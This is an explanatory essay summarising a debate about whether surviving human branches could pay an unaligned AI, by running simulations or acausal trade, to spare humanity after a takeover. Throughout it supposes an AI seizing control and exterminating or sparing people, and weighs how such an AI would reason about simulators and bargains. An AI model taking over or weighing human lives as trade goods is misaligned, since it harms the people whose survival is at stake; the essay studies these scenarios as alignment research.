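Matolcsi answers that people in A can sample the possible AIs. They know what the world was like before the toss, so they can simulate its later history many times, see which AIs people build, and reward those AIs. Suppose there are 100 possible AIs, all equally likely. Each rules only a hundredth of the lost branches but also receives a hundredth of the rewards, so each faces the same terms as if it were the only possible AI. If people in A choose their samples with a quantum device and Everett's many-worlds interpretation is right, every possible AI gets a partner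 in some branch. The sampling has to be accurate, and how accurate it can be depends partly on how long ago the branches separated.

The AI in B has to work out what people in A would reward. It has the writings that both branches inherited, which include proposals like this one. Matolcsi says he published his mainly to give such an AI evidence that some humans want to make the trade. Earlier, Turchin (2021) addressed an unfriendly AI directly in *Message to Any Future AI* and offered it practical reasons not to exterminate humanity.

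Like the charter, these writings can't show what the survivors decided. One commenter suggested that an AI unable to tell whether the survivors would go through with the deal might put the chance at one half, and would still find the deal worthwhile. In the example above, that lowers q from two thirds to one third, which is well over one eleventh.

Soares also argued that people can't say what they want precisely enough for an AI to deliver it. Asking it to do what is good leaves almost everything undefined. Matolcsi avoids most of this problem by asking only that the AI leave people alone. He adds that an AI trained on human approval should be good at predicting what would earn more of it.

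### Does anyone have to run the simulations?

Matolcsi considers his plan essentially the same as acausal trade, but describes it in terms of simulations because he finds that less confusing. Several commenters thought the simulations added nothing. In their view, people in A only need to predict which AIs would spare humans and then make what those AIs value.

For an AI that wants paperclips wherever they are, the number of simulations doesn't matter. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a thousand. People in each surviving branch then have to give the AI about 1,000 planets to match the one planet that an AI gives up in each of the other 999. They could run 100 simulations and give 10 planets for each, or make one prediction and give 1,000. The total is 1,000 planets either way, so the AI compares the same two quantities of paperclips.

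Soares made this point in the discussion with a more extreme case. If humanity survives in only a billionth of reality but simulates the AI a trillion times there, simulated copies outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. If people asked for the whole universe, the AI should still refuse, because they could offer it at most a billionth of reality in return. Soares had first thought Matolcsi was proposing this trade. When Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, pointed out that the proposal was to ask for only one planet, Soares agreed that the deal could be worthwhile, but he still thought the number of copies was irrelevant.

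The number would matter to an AI that cared about what its copies experienced, since most of them would then live in A's simulations. Soares regards this version as a threat that such an AI should ignore. Matolcsi disagrees, because even the copies that refuse would get a computer to run on and, he hopes, be glad to exist.

His better argument is that the first AI to take over may not reason the way his critics expect. As in Newcomb's problem, the chance of being in a simulation gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate, so running simulations could persuade an AI that would never trade because of a prediction alone. Matolcsi also suspects that people in A would need something like a simulation to predict the AI reliably, and he expects running one to take few resources compared with the reward.

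Greenblatt prefers prediction for AIs with better decision theories, but sees a timing problem. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting what people in A would do. If its choice doesn't depend on theirs, and they know this, they have no reason to reward it.

Simulations also raise a moral problem that prediction might avoid, since they could fill whole planets with suffering people. Matolcsi suggests simulating humans without consciousness or having volunteers from outside play their parts, and failing that, giving everyone a happy afterlife. He can't remove the AI's consciousness in the same way, because if people in A never simulated a conscious AI, then a conscious AI in B would know that its world was real.

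### Counter-simulations

Lucius Bushnaq suggested that an AI that has won might also run simulations, to reassure its younger self. Suppose people survive in one branch in a hundred and run a million simulations. If the AI in each of the other 99 branches ran 100,000, a young AI could be about 91 per cent sure that humans were not simulating it. Each AI can run fewer simulations than the humans do because AIs control 99 times as many branches.

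But this shouldn't change the decision of an AI that only wants paperclips. If the counter-simulations carry no reward, nothing it does in them matters, so it still has to weigh 10 planets in one of A's simulations against one planet in the real world. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid humanity by rewarding copies that *didn't* spare people. Some humans would give up far more than a planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to keep one. A paperclip maximiser also can't tempt its younger self with planets full of paperclips, since it would have made those paperclips anyway.

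He is less sure about an AI that cares only about its own survival. Such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and let every copy live forever. He says he doesn't know how a young AI would respond to that prospect.

Bushnaq also doubted that simulations could improve humanity's bargaining position. Someone who would win a fight over a pie one time in a hundred can expect a settlement of about a hundredth of the pie, and promising to run simulations after a victory doesn't make that share larger. Bushnaq couldn't say whether humanity's share would be enough for an hour, a year or a billion years of survival. Greenblatt thought that a hundred-millionth of all resources should be enough to keep people alive. On either view, the trade only moves resources between branches, so how much it can help the branches where humanity loses depends on how often humanity wins.

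### Rival simulators and better offers

Soares wonders why an AI should assume that its simulators want it to be kind. They might reward it for being very good at pursuing its own goals, or for making corkscrews as well as paperclips. If the AI can imagine thousands of simulators with different wishes, it may as well ignore them all.

Matolcsi replies that few of them would choose to simulate the Earth just before it builds a powerful AI. Humanity's descendants have an obvious interest in that moment. Unaligned AIs from the same history might be interested too, but he thinks they have no better reason to simulate it than surviving humans do.

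One commenter suggested that the ancestors of crocodiles may have been much more likely than ours to found a lasting civilisation. Their descendants would then control more branches, and an AI might do better to find out what they want. Others mentioned crows, but Matolcsi doubted that intelligent crows would reward an AI for looking after our crows, any more than we care especially about baboons. Some of the people who may one day run the simulations are afraid for their families now and have said so in writing, whereas no crow 50 million years ago worried that primates would win or hoped that its descendants would do something about it.

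The AI might also get a better offer. Soares imagined that an AI in another lost branch wants staples and offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in B turns one planet into staples. Matolcsi expects few AIs to compete for the Earth in particular, because most would have no special attachment to it and so wouldn't offer more for it than for any other planet.

Matolcsi had hoped to win more from an AI that wants only to survive, but the competition for its cooperation is tougher. People in A would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed the world over to an AI that shares human values, give it a 50 per cent chance if it only spared people, and give it at most 25 per cent if it did neither. But an AI that accepts such an offer might accept it from anyone who runs enough simulations, and commenters expected other civilisations to bid for its resources too. Matolcsi agreed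 that this part of the plan would probably fail.

Soares thinks the most likely buyers are much closer. The AI could scan people's brains before killing them, store the scans, and sell them to aliens it met while expanding. If those aliens were willing to trade two stars for one, they wouldn't need to hide and pretend that the AI's world was a simulation. They could give one star for the people and add another as a gift. But aliens might buy humans for reasons of their own, so he expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant. Matolcsi would still run simulations, partly because an AI might find that no friendly aliens live within its reach.

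### Other uses for the planets

Even if the AI would accept, people in A might prefer to keep their planets. If they care only about the total number of good lives, the trade would reduce that total, since they give up ten planets in A for each one they save in B. Soares goes further and guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two half its size, because people enjoy themselves more when they are together.

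A commenter on his 2022 post found this wildly wrong. The commenter saw little to gain from adding people beyond a certain number, and would choose a guaranteed future for 100 million people, including loved ones, over a 1 per cent chance of anything at all. The trade depends on people with values like these, who care less about the last ten planets in A than about the first one in B. Matolcsi thinks a small minority with such values could provide the resources for it, as long as the rest of their civilisation let them.

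They would still have to explain why they don't simply make more people in A. Habryka suggested recreating the Earth there as a kind of reserve, which would be easier than bargaining with an AI in another branch. Another commenter proposed simulating many possible worlds, finding people who were about to die, and bringing them out to live in A. Either scheme would give people in A the company of people very like their lost counterparts, without the AI in B having to agree to anything. But the people in B would still die, so neither scheme would satisfy someone who wants those particular people to go on living there.

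## Is a recent or an old branch point better for cooperation?

The fair coin made cooperation easy for people in A and people in B because it gave each branch half of the total weight. For every branch that an AI took over, there was another in which people had the resources to help. But a coin toss won't decide what a real superintelligence wants. If humanity loses control in one branch, the branches in which it keeps control may be extremely rare, or may have split off long before anyone built a computer.

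Soares made this his main objection in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He asked, if an AI takes over in B, who is going to give it something in return for sparing the people there?

### Close relatives and distant cousins

The payers might be the same people as in B, in a branch that split off minutes before the takeover. They have the same memories and children, so they care a great deal about what happens in B. They know which AI was about to take over, and they probably reason about promises exactly as people in B do. But by then somebody had already built the AI, and a few minutes of good luck are unlikely to change its goals, so nearly all of these people lose to it too.

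Those who give up resources to help us might also be any intelligent species anywhere. Many such species may have survived, but they would have no special reason to choose our civilisation from the vast number that were lost. Soares thinks that moving the branch point between the two extremes only replaces one of these problems with the other.

People in different branches may come to see each other as strangers soon after the branches split. Soares once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that a different person would get to eat it. Someone who feels that way about a branch that split off seconds ago can't count on much sympathy from one that split off before she was born.

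The invented figures below show why the best branch point may lie between the extremes.

| When the other branch split off | Chance that it survives if yours is lost | Chance that its people would pay for you | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before the takeover | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |
| 50 years before | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 10,000 years before | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The answer depends on how fast the chance of survival (second column) rises and how fast people's concern (third column) falls as the branch point gets older. Greenblatt guesses that people would care at least a tenth as much about a branch that split off 35 years ago as about the nearest ones, because many of them and their children would exist there too. On that guess, the older branch point is better for a rescue if 35 years of separation makes survival more than ten times as likely.

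The original exchange, in which each group produces what the other values, works best if both branches survive, so it does no harm if they share the same fate. A rescue, by contrast, requires one branch to survive and the other to fail. A recent branch point therefore suits people who want to trade forests for cathedrals, but it rarely helps people who want insurance.

### A 20 per cent chance and 20 per cent of the branches

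Suppose someone hands you a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You might reasonably give heads a 50 per cent chance, but that number describes only your ignorance. Even if Everett was right, tossing the coin will produce heads in all of the branches or in none, rather than in half.

Soares thinks that the arrival of advanced AI may be a toss of this kind. *Alignment*, the task of giving an AI the goals its builders intend, may be easy enough for our civilisation to solve despite its mistakes, or it may be far beyond us. We can't tell which, but the answer is the same in every branch that split off recently. So someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of surviving should not conclude that it survives in 20 per cent of those branches. Soares guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other.

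This makes insurance less useful to people in B. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable, in which case half of the recent branches succeed, or so hard that practically none do. Before the outcome is known, the chance of success is 25 per cent. If an AI then takes over in B, the probability that alignment was too hard rises from one half to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. If it was too hard, practically no recent branch can help the people in B.

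The deal could still work if the AI in B is uncertain too. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a surviving branch exists for every lost one, an offer of ten planets for one is worth about 3.3 planets to it. But an AI that understands how it came to have its goals may soon work out which kind of world it is in.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares counts in *bits*. One bit corresponds to one fair quantum coin toss, so a branch that depends on one particular result has half of the total weight, and a branch that depends on 75 particular results has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one part in 4 × 10²². He chose 75 because 2⁷⁵ is roughly the number of stars that the survivors could ever reach. If their branches had a weight of only 2⁻⁷⁵, they could hand over every star they owned and pay the AIs in the lost branches about one star each. (The figures from Toby Ord that Matolcsi cites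 imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. With 100 billion stars in each, the total would be closer to 2⁷⁰, but five bits make little difference to the argument.)

Matolcsi took the number for an estimate and replied that he didn't believe humanity's chances were so low. Soares later explained that he had meant it as the threshold at which the survivors can no longer buy a star. He also guessed that the real weight is probably far below 2⁻⁷⁵ if we count only branches with people whom the dead would recognise as themselves.

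He was thinking there of people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. For people alive in 2024, he guessed that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 lucky tosses, but he hadn't considered it in detail. He thought 75 would very likely be enough if the tosses started 50 years earlier, because chance would then have produced a largely different set of people.

Matolcsi thinks the world is too chaotic, even over five years, for the odds to be as long as those of 75 coin tosses all landing heads. A war might destroy Taiwan and halt the development of computer chips, or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. Each is improbable, but far more likely than 75 heads in a row.

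He also argued from Soares's choice to work on reducing the danger from AI. A chance event at Soares's conception determined that he was born instead of a less gifted sibling. If all the chance events of the last 50 years can change humanity's prospects by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then everything Soares does with his life can change them by no more than that, and he would do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria.

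The same argument works over a single year. If humanity survives in 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches, it survives in at most ten times that fraction of the luckiest tenth, or about 2⁻⁷². Matolcsi estimates that people like Soares do about a hundredth of a year more work in a lucky branch than in a typical one, because fewer of them fall ill or ruin their careers in a scandal. A full year of such work would then improve humanity's chances by at most a hundred times 2⁻⁷², or about 2⁻⁶⁵. (Matolcsi gave the looser limit of 2⁻⁶².) With the whole future at stake, even that might be worth a year's effort, but he thinks it would not be if the surviving fraction were 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

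For an earlier branch point, Greenblatt supposed that a takeover would be one ten-billionth more likely if Soares had never been born. One chance event about 35 years ago could have decided whether he was born, so among branches that split off then, at least about one in ten billion should survive. That is almost four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. For branches that split off ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined ten lucky tosses sparing Soares an illness and giving him an extra week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would lower the risk by about one part in ten trillion, which is still billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

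Soares answered that he would keep working even in a deterministic universe, as long as he didn't know how it would end. He works for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter, and he agrees that survival may not be rare in those worlds. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his work lowers the risk by a billionth and a 90 per cent chance that nothing anyone does will help. His work then lowers the risk by a ten-billionth on average, just as in Greenblatt's example. But in the hopeless case the survivors might have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and if an AI has taken over in B, B is probably a hopeless case.

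Greenblatt admitted that his argument was messy for roughly this reason. It averages over facts we don't know, while the trade depends on the weights of the branches. The argument shows that nobody who thinks such work is worthwhile can be sure that survival is astronomically rare, but it doesn't establish how common survivors are if humanity fails.

### Which civilisations were real?

An older branch point should make survivors more common, but Soares thinks they would have trouble finding the people they want to help. He imagines that one branch in a billion contains a civilisation much more competent than ours, which survives, while the others all fail. The survivors toss 30 quantum coins to pick one of the billion lost civilisations, since 2³⁰ is about a billion, and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Because the coins land differently in different branches, every lost civilisation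 gets help in some branch.

Soares calculated that each would receive a quintillionth of a universe, but a billionth times a millionth is a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵). Each share is therefore a thousand times larger than he thought, or more than 30 million stars. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he considered even the smaller share enough to keep people alive.

He objects that the survivors have to draw from all the civilisations that might have existed, as far as they can tell, because they have no list of those that really did. If 50 bits of uncertainty remain, only one draw in 2⁵⁰ picks a real one.

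| What the survivors know and spend | Bits lost | Payment for each lost branch |
|---|---|---|
| They know whom to help and spend everything | 30 | 35 trillion stars |
| They know whom to help and spend a millionth | 50 | 34 million stars |
| They have 50 bits of uncertainty and spend everything | 80 | 1/32 of a star |
| They have 50 bits of uncertainty and spend a millionth | 100 | one 34-millionth of a star |

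Soares thinks 50 bits is a generous assumption. Even mature superintelligences might be left with 1,000 bits, and what they offered in exchange would then be worth practically nothing.

Matolcsi asks the AI for only a planet, however, so a star is a misleading unit for this deal. The Sun has the mass of about 333,000 Earths, so 1/32 of a similar star would still supply enough mass for about 10,000 Earths. In the last row of the table, the amount offered falls to a hundredth of an Earth, which is too little.

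If sparing people delays the AI, the trade fails much sooner. Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay could make the AI lose up to one part in 100 million of everything it could reach. If only one branch in a billion survives, the survivors can't make up for that loss even if they know exactly whom to help and give away all they have. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both accept that trade becomes difficult when survival is this rare, so the survivors are in a bad position long before they have used up 75 bits.

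To explain why so much uncertainty would remain, Soares compares history to a gas. Suppose someone squeezed a gas into one corner of a box long ago, and it has since spread out. We can easily describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules today, because almost any arrangement with the right temperature and pressure will do. But if we ran the laws of physics backwards from that arrangement, the gas would almost certainly not return to the corner. The arrangements that would return are a tiny fraction of the total, and they are scattered so finely among the rest that measuring the pressure doesn't help us find them. Soares pictures them as thin, wiggly curves drawn all over a disk, which makes it very hard to pick a point that lies on one.

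The universe also began in a highly ordered state about 13 billion years ago, and only the branches that physics produces from that state have appreciable weight. People in A can invent a believable lost civilisation, but it probably doesn't exist in any branch. Starting the simulation a few years earlier helps little, because they would have to guess the details of that moment too. To find the real branches reliably, they might have to simulate much of the quantum multiverse from the start.

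The *entropy* of the survivors' beliefs is roughly the number of bits needed to single out one of the possibilities that remain open. A recent branch point keeps this entropy low because people in A share B's history up to the split and have to guess only what happened in B afterwards.

The commenter avturchin suggested that the survivors' mistakes would cancel out. If people in A reward the wrong AI, it may be the right one for another branch, and survivors elsewhere may mistakenly reward the AI in B. He would therefore ignore the counting and consider only how often humanity succeeds. If it succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, survivors should offer about ten planets for each planet spared. This works if every mistaken guess matches some real civilisation, but Soares argues that nearly all of them match none.

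### The AI cannot tell either

Matolcsi's better answer is that the AI in B knows no more about which histories are real than people in A do. In his earlier example, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI thinks it two-thirds likely that its world is simulated. Suppose it then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Some of these details may be very unlikely in a real history, but the AI can't tell which. It therefore considers them as likely in a real world as in a simulated one, and its estimate stays at two thirds.

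Matolcsi made the same point with a puzzle that doesn't involve branches. One AI is in the real world and another is in a simulation. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews. God tells both that they are the only two AIs in existence, that the simulated one will receive ten real planets if it gives up a planet, and that the real one will receive nothing. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the simulators got nearly everything about the real AI wrong.

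Soares thought the argument relied on God's announcement, which implies that the two worlds have similar weight. Without it, an AI should think it much more likely that its history came about naturally than that simulators happened to choose exactly that history from the 2ᴺ they might have chosen, where N is the entropy of their beliefs. Another commenter, dxu, supported him by imagining an ideal reasoner that gives higher probability to theories with shorter descriptions. A simulated AI takes longer to describe than a real one, because the description has to specify a simulation as well as a branch. Matolcsi replied that describing a real AI also requires locating it on some planet, and that locating a computer on a different planet takes no longer.

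The two men agreed to bet $100 and let judges decide. While they were working out the terms, Matolcsi persuaded Soares on two points. The first was that although the survivors may be very uncertain about history, their simulations run in a branch with substantial weight, so the simulations aren't rare in the way that an arbitrary point on the disk is. The survivors could even wait until a real alien species nearby was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that as their sample. The second point was that AIs should take the deal even if the survivors' beliefs have high entropy, provided that the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict how the values of simulated and real AIs will differ.

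If Soares was right to change his mind, we can remove the 50 bits of uncertainty from the table. People in A would only have to make sure that the AI in B can't rule out being one of theirs, and they can do that without finding B. An old branch point then has one less disadvantage, although the survivors still lose 30 bits if only one branch in a billion survives.

The concession did not satisfy dxu. If most of the histories that the survivors might simulate never happened anywhere, dxu argued, an AI should expect many simulated worlds to look noticeably unlike a real one, so finding nothing odd would be evidence that it is in the real world. That is fair, but the deal can survive a lot of such evidence. Suppose only one in ten of the simulations in Matolcsi's example looks flawless. There are then 0.2 simulated AIs that see nothing wrong for every real one, so an AI that sees nothing wrong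 should put its chance of being in a simulation at 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. That is still above the one eleventh at which ten planets for one becomes worthwhile. The deal fails only if fewer than one simulation in 20 looks flawless.

Matolcsi therefore sees no reason to count only branches that split off recently. The survivors could have split off 200 years ago. They only have to be similar enough to us that his proposing the deal here is evidence that somebody there would think of it too. He thinks this condition is not hard to meet, because the idea comes naturally to anyone who was once unsure whether AI would go well.

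But the evidence gets weaker as the branch point gets older. When Matolcsi wrote that our decision to pay would be partly responsible for saving us, Soares compared him to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilisation that split off long ago, but not for branches that contain genetic copies of people alive today, because he thinks the copies' decisions are quite strongly correlated with ours.

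The AI only has to think it likely enough that somebody will compensate it, without knowing who, and it can infer that from what it knows about civilisations in general. A weak correlation is a bigger problem for people in A who are deciding whether to compensate the AI, since they can't expect their own decision to be much evidence of what a distantly related civilisation would do for them.

An AI might conclude that humans hardly ever succeed, and Matolcsi suggests ways the survivors could make it less sure. They could simulate worlds even less prepared for AI than ours, so that an AI in a badly run world would suspect that better-run ones exist. They could simulate small universes, so that an AI would suspect that its simulators live in a much larger one. They could also tamper with simulated AIs to make them underestimate humanity's chances, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own low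 estimate, though he isn't sure that this would be ethical. These methods may raise the AI's expectations, but they don't give the survivors more planets to offer it.

### Pooling the risk with strangers

If our relatives are likely to fail when we do, we could look for partners who share no history with us. Greenblatt proposed a kind of mutual insurance among all the civilisations that look about as competent as ours. Those that survive would compensate the AIs in those that don't.

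Soares appeared to put the chance of an AI takeover at about 85 per cent. Greenblatt asked him to imagine the worst tenth of the cases in which our civilisation loses control, where alignment turns out to be very hard. Greenblatt argued that even then, surely more than 0.1 per cent of similar-looking civilisations would keep control of their universes, which he thought would easily be enough to bail out the rest. He put the chance of a takeover at about 35 per cent himself, and guessed that 30 per cent of such civilisations would survive even in the worst tenth of cases, though he hadn't thought about it very carefully.

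In Soares's summary of the arithmetic, each member promises to spend a millionth of its universe on the others if it survives. If one in a thousand survives, the AI in each lost universe can get a billionth of a universe. If the AIs insist on getting a thousand times what they give up, the humans or aliens they spare get a trillionth of a universe, which is still tens of billions of stars.

But a billionth would not compensate an AI that lost one part in 100 million by waiting a year. Each survivor would have to spend one part in 100,000 to cover that loss, or one part in 10,000 to offer ten times the loss, as Matolcsi proposes. The larger amount is a hundred times the millionth in Soares's example, but a civilisation that badly wanted insurance could still spend that much.

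Soares's main worry was that the whole pool might fail together. Much of his pessimism comes from the possibility that alignment requires a far more competent civilisation than ours. If so, aliens who look about as competent as we do will fail for the same reason, and insuring ourselves with them is hardly better than insuring ourselves with every branch of human history since about 12,000 years ago. An older branch point removes the mistakes that two civilisations inherited from the same ancestors, but not a difficulty in computer science itself.

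Soares also doubted that competent civilisations would join the insurance pool. They could find better insurance, for example by bargaining with the AI that their own rebels might have launched, because they would know much more about its goals. To attract them, the pool would have to ask them to ignore their own competence when deciding, which Soares compared to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Aliens who did bargain for our survival might also misunderstand what we want and give each of us freedom and a generous supply of wishes, which many people would not survive.

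Greenblatt answered that nobody has to fool a more competent civilisation into joining. Soares himself estimates a chance of about 15 per cent that we will be the ones who give up resources. People similarly buy life insurance while they are young and healthy because nobody knows yet who will need it.

Another commenter, James Faville, proposed a way to keep that 15 per cent relevant even after an AI has taken over. He pointed out that the aligned AI humanity builds if it succeeds would do the bargaining, rather than people today. A civilisation's success depends on physical facts, such as who lived and what they built, and on logical facts about what sort of AI such a civilisation ends up with. Faville suggested that the traders take into account all physical history up to some point near the present, but set aside some of the logical facts. They would treat the difficulty of alignment as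 an updateless agent treats an unknown digit of pi.

Suppose alignment has a 15 per cent chance of being easy, in which case nearly everyone succeeds, and is otherwise hard, in which case nearly everyone fails. An AI that has won because alignment is hard, and that takes this fact into account, finds nobody to trade with. If it sets the fact aside, the weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ no longer matters, and it only needs at least 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, planets in the easy case for each planet it gives up in the hard one. An offer of ten is therefore good enough.

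Soares said that a civilisation can't sensibly ignore its own competence, because that competence is tied to its ability to reason. Faville replied that this may be true of people but not of the AI they build, whose thinking needn't depend on how competent its makers were. But if alignment is hard as a matter of mathematics, his proposal would have the AI that wins give up a real planet for paperclips in an impossible world. Faville wasn't sure how many AIs built on Earth would reason updatelessly.

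He guessed that if humanity lost control and had no easier way to survive, some kind of insurance trade would save a substantial part of it about 30 per cent of the time. Greenblatt made what he called a wild guess that insurance had a 35 per cent chance of mattering given his own view of the risks and a 20 per cent chance given Soares's. No observation supports any of these figures. Greenblatt also agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than trade to secure humanity's survival.

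### Choosing different plans on purpose

If branches fail together because they all make the same choice, they could try to make different choices from one another. *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* is a May 2025 post about this idea. The following example suggests that branches should sometimes randomize.

Suppose the ancestors have two plans for building a safe AI, exactly one of which works. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is the first and a 40 per cent chance that it is the second. If they choose the first, either all of their descendants survive or none do. If they instead let a quantum device choose the second plan 1 per cent of the time, some branches will survive whichever plan works.

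| Policy | If the first plan works | If the second plan works | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the first plan | 100% of branches survive | none survive | 60% |
| Use the second plan in 1% of branches | 99% survive | 1% survive | 59.8% |

The ancestors accept a chance of survival that is 0.2 percentage points lower to ensure that there are always survivors who can compensate the AIs. If the second plan works, each surviving branch has to compensate the AIs in 99 lost branches. If each AI loses one part in 100 million, the survivors give up about a millionth of their resources, or a hundred-thousandth if they offer ten times the loss.

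The device turns the ancestors' uncertainty about the plans into a difference between branches. It also makes the branch point very recent, so the survivors know exactly whom they are rescuing and still care about them. But the scheme works only if Everett is right. If only one branch is real, randomising slightly lowers the chance of survival and creates nobody to help. At least one of the plans must also work, because every branch will fail if alignment is beyond anything the ancestors could try.
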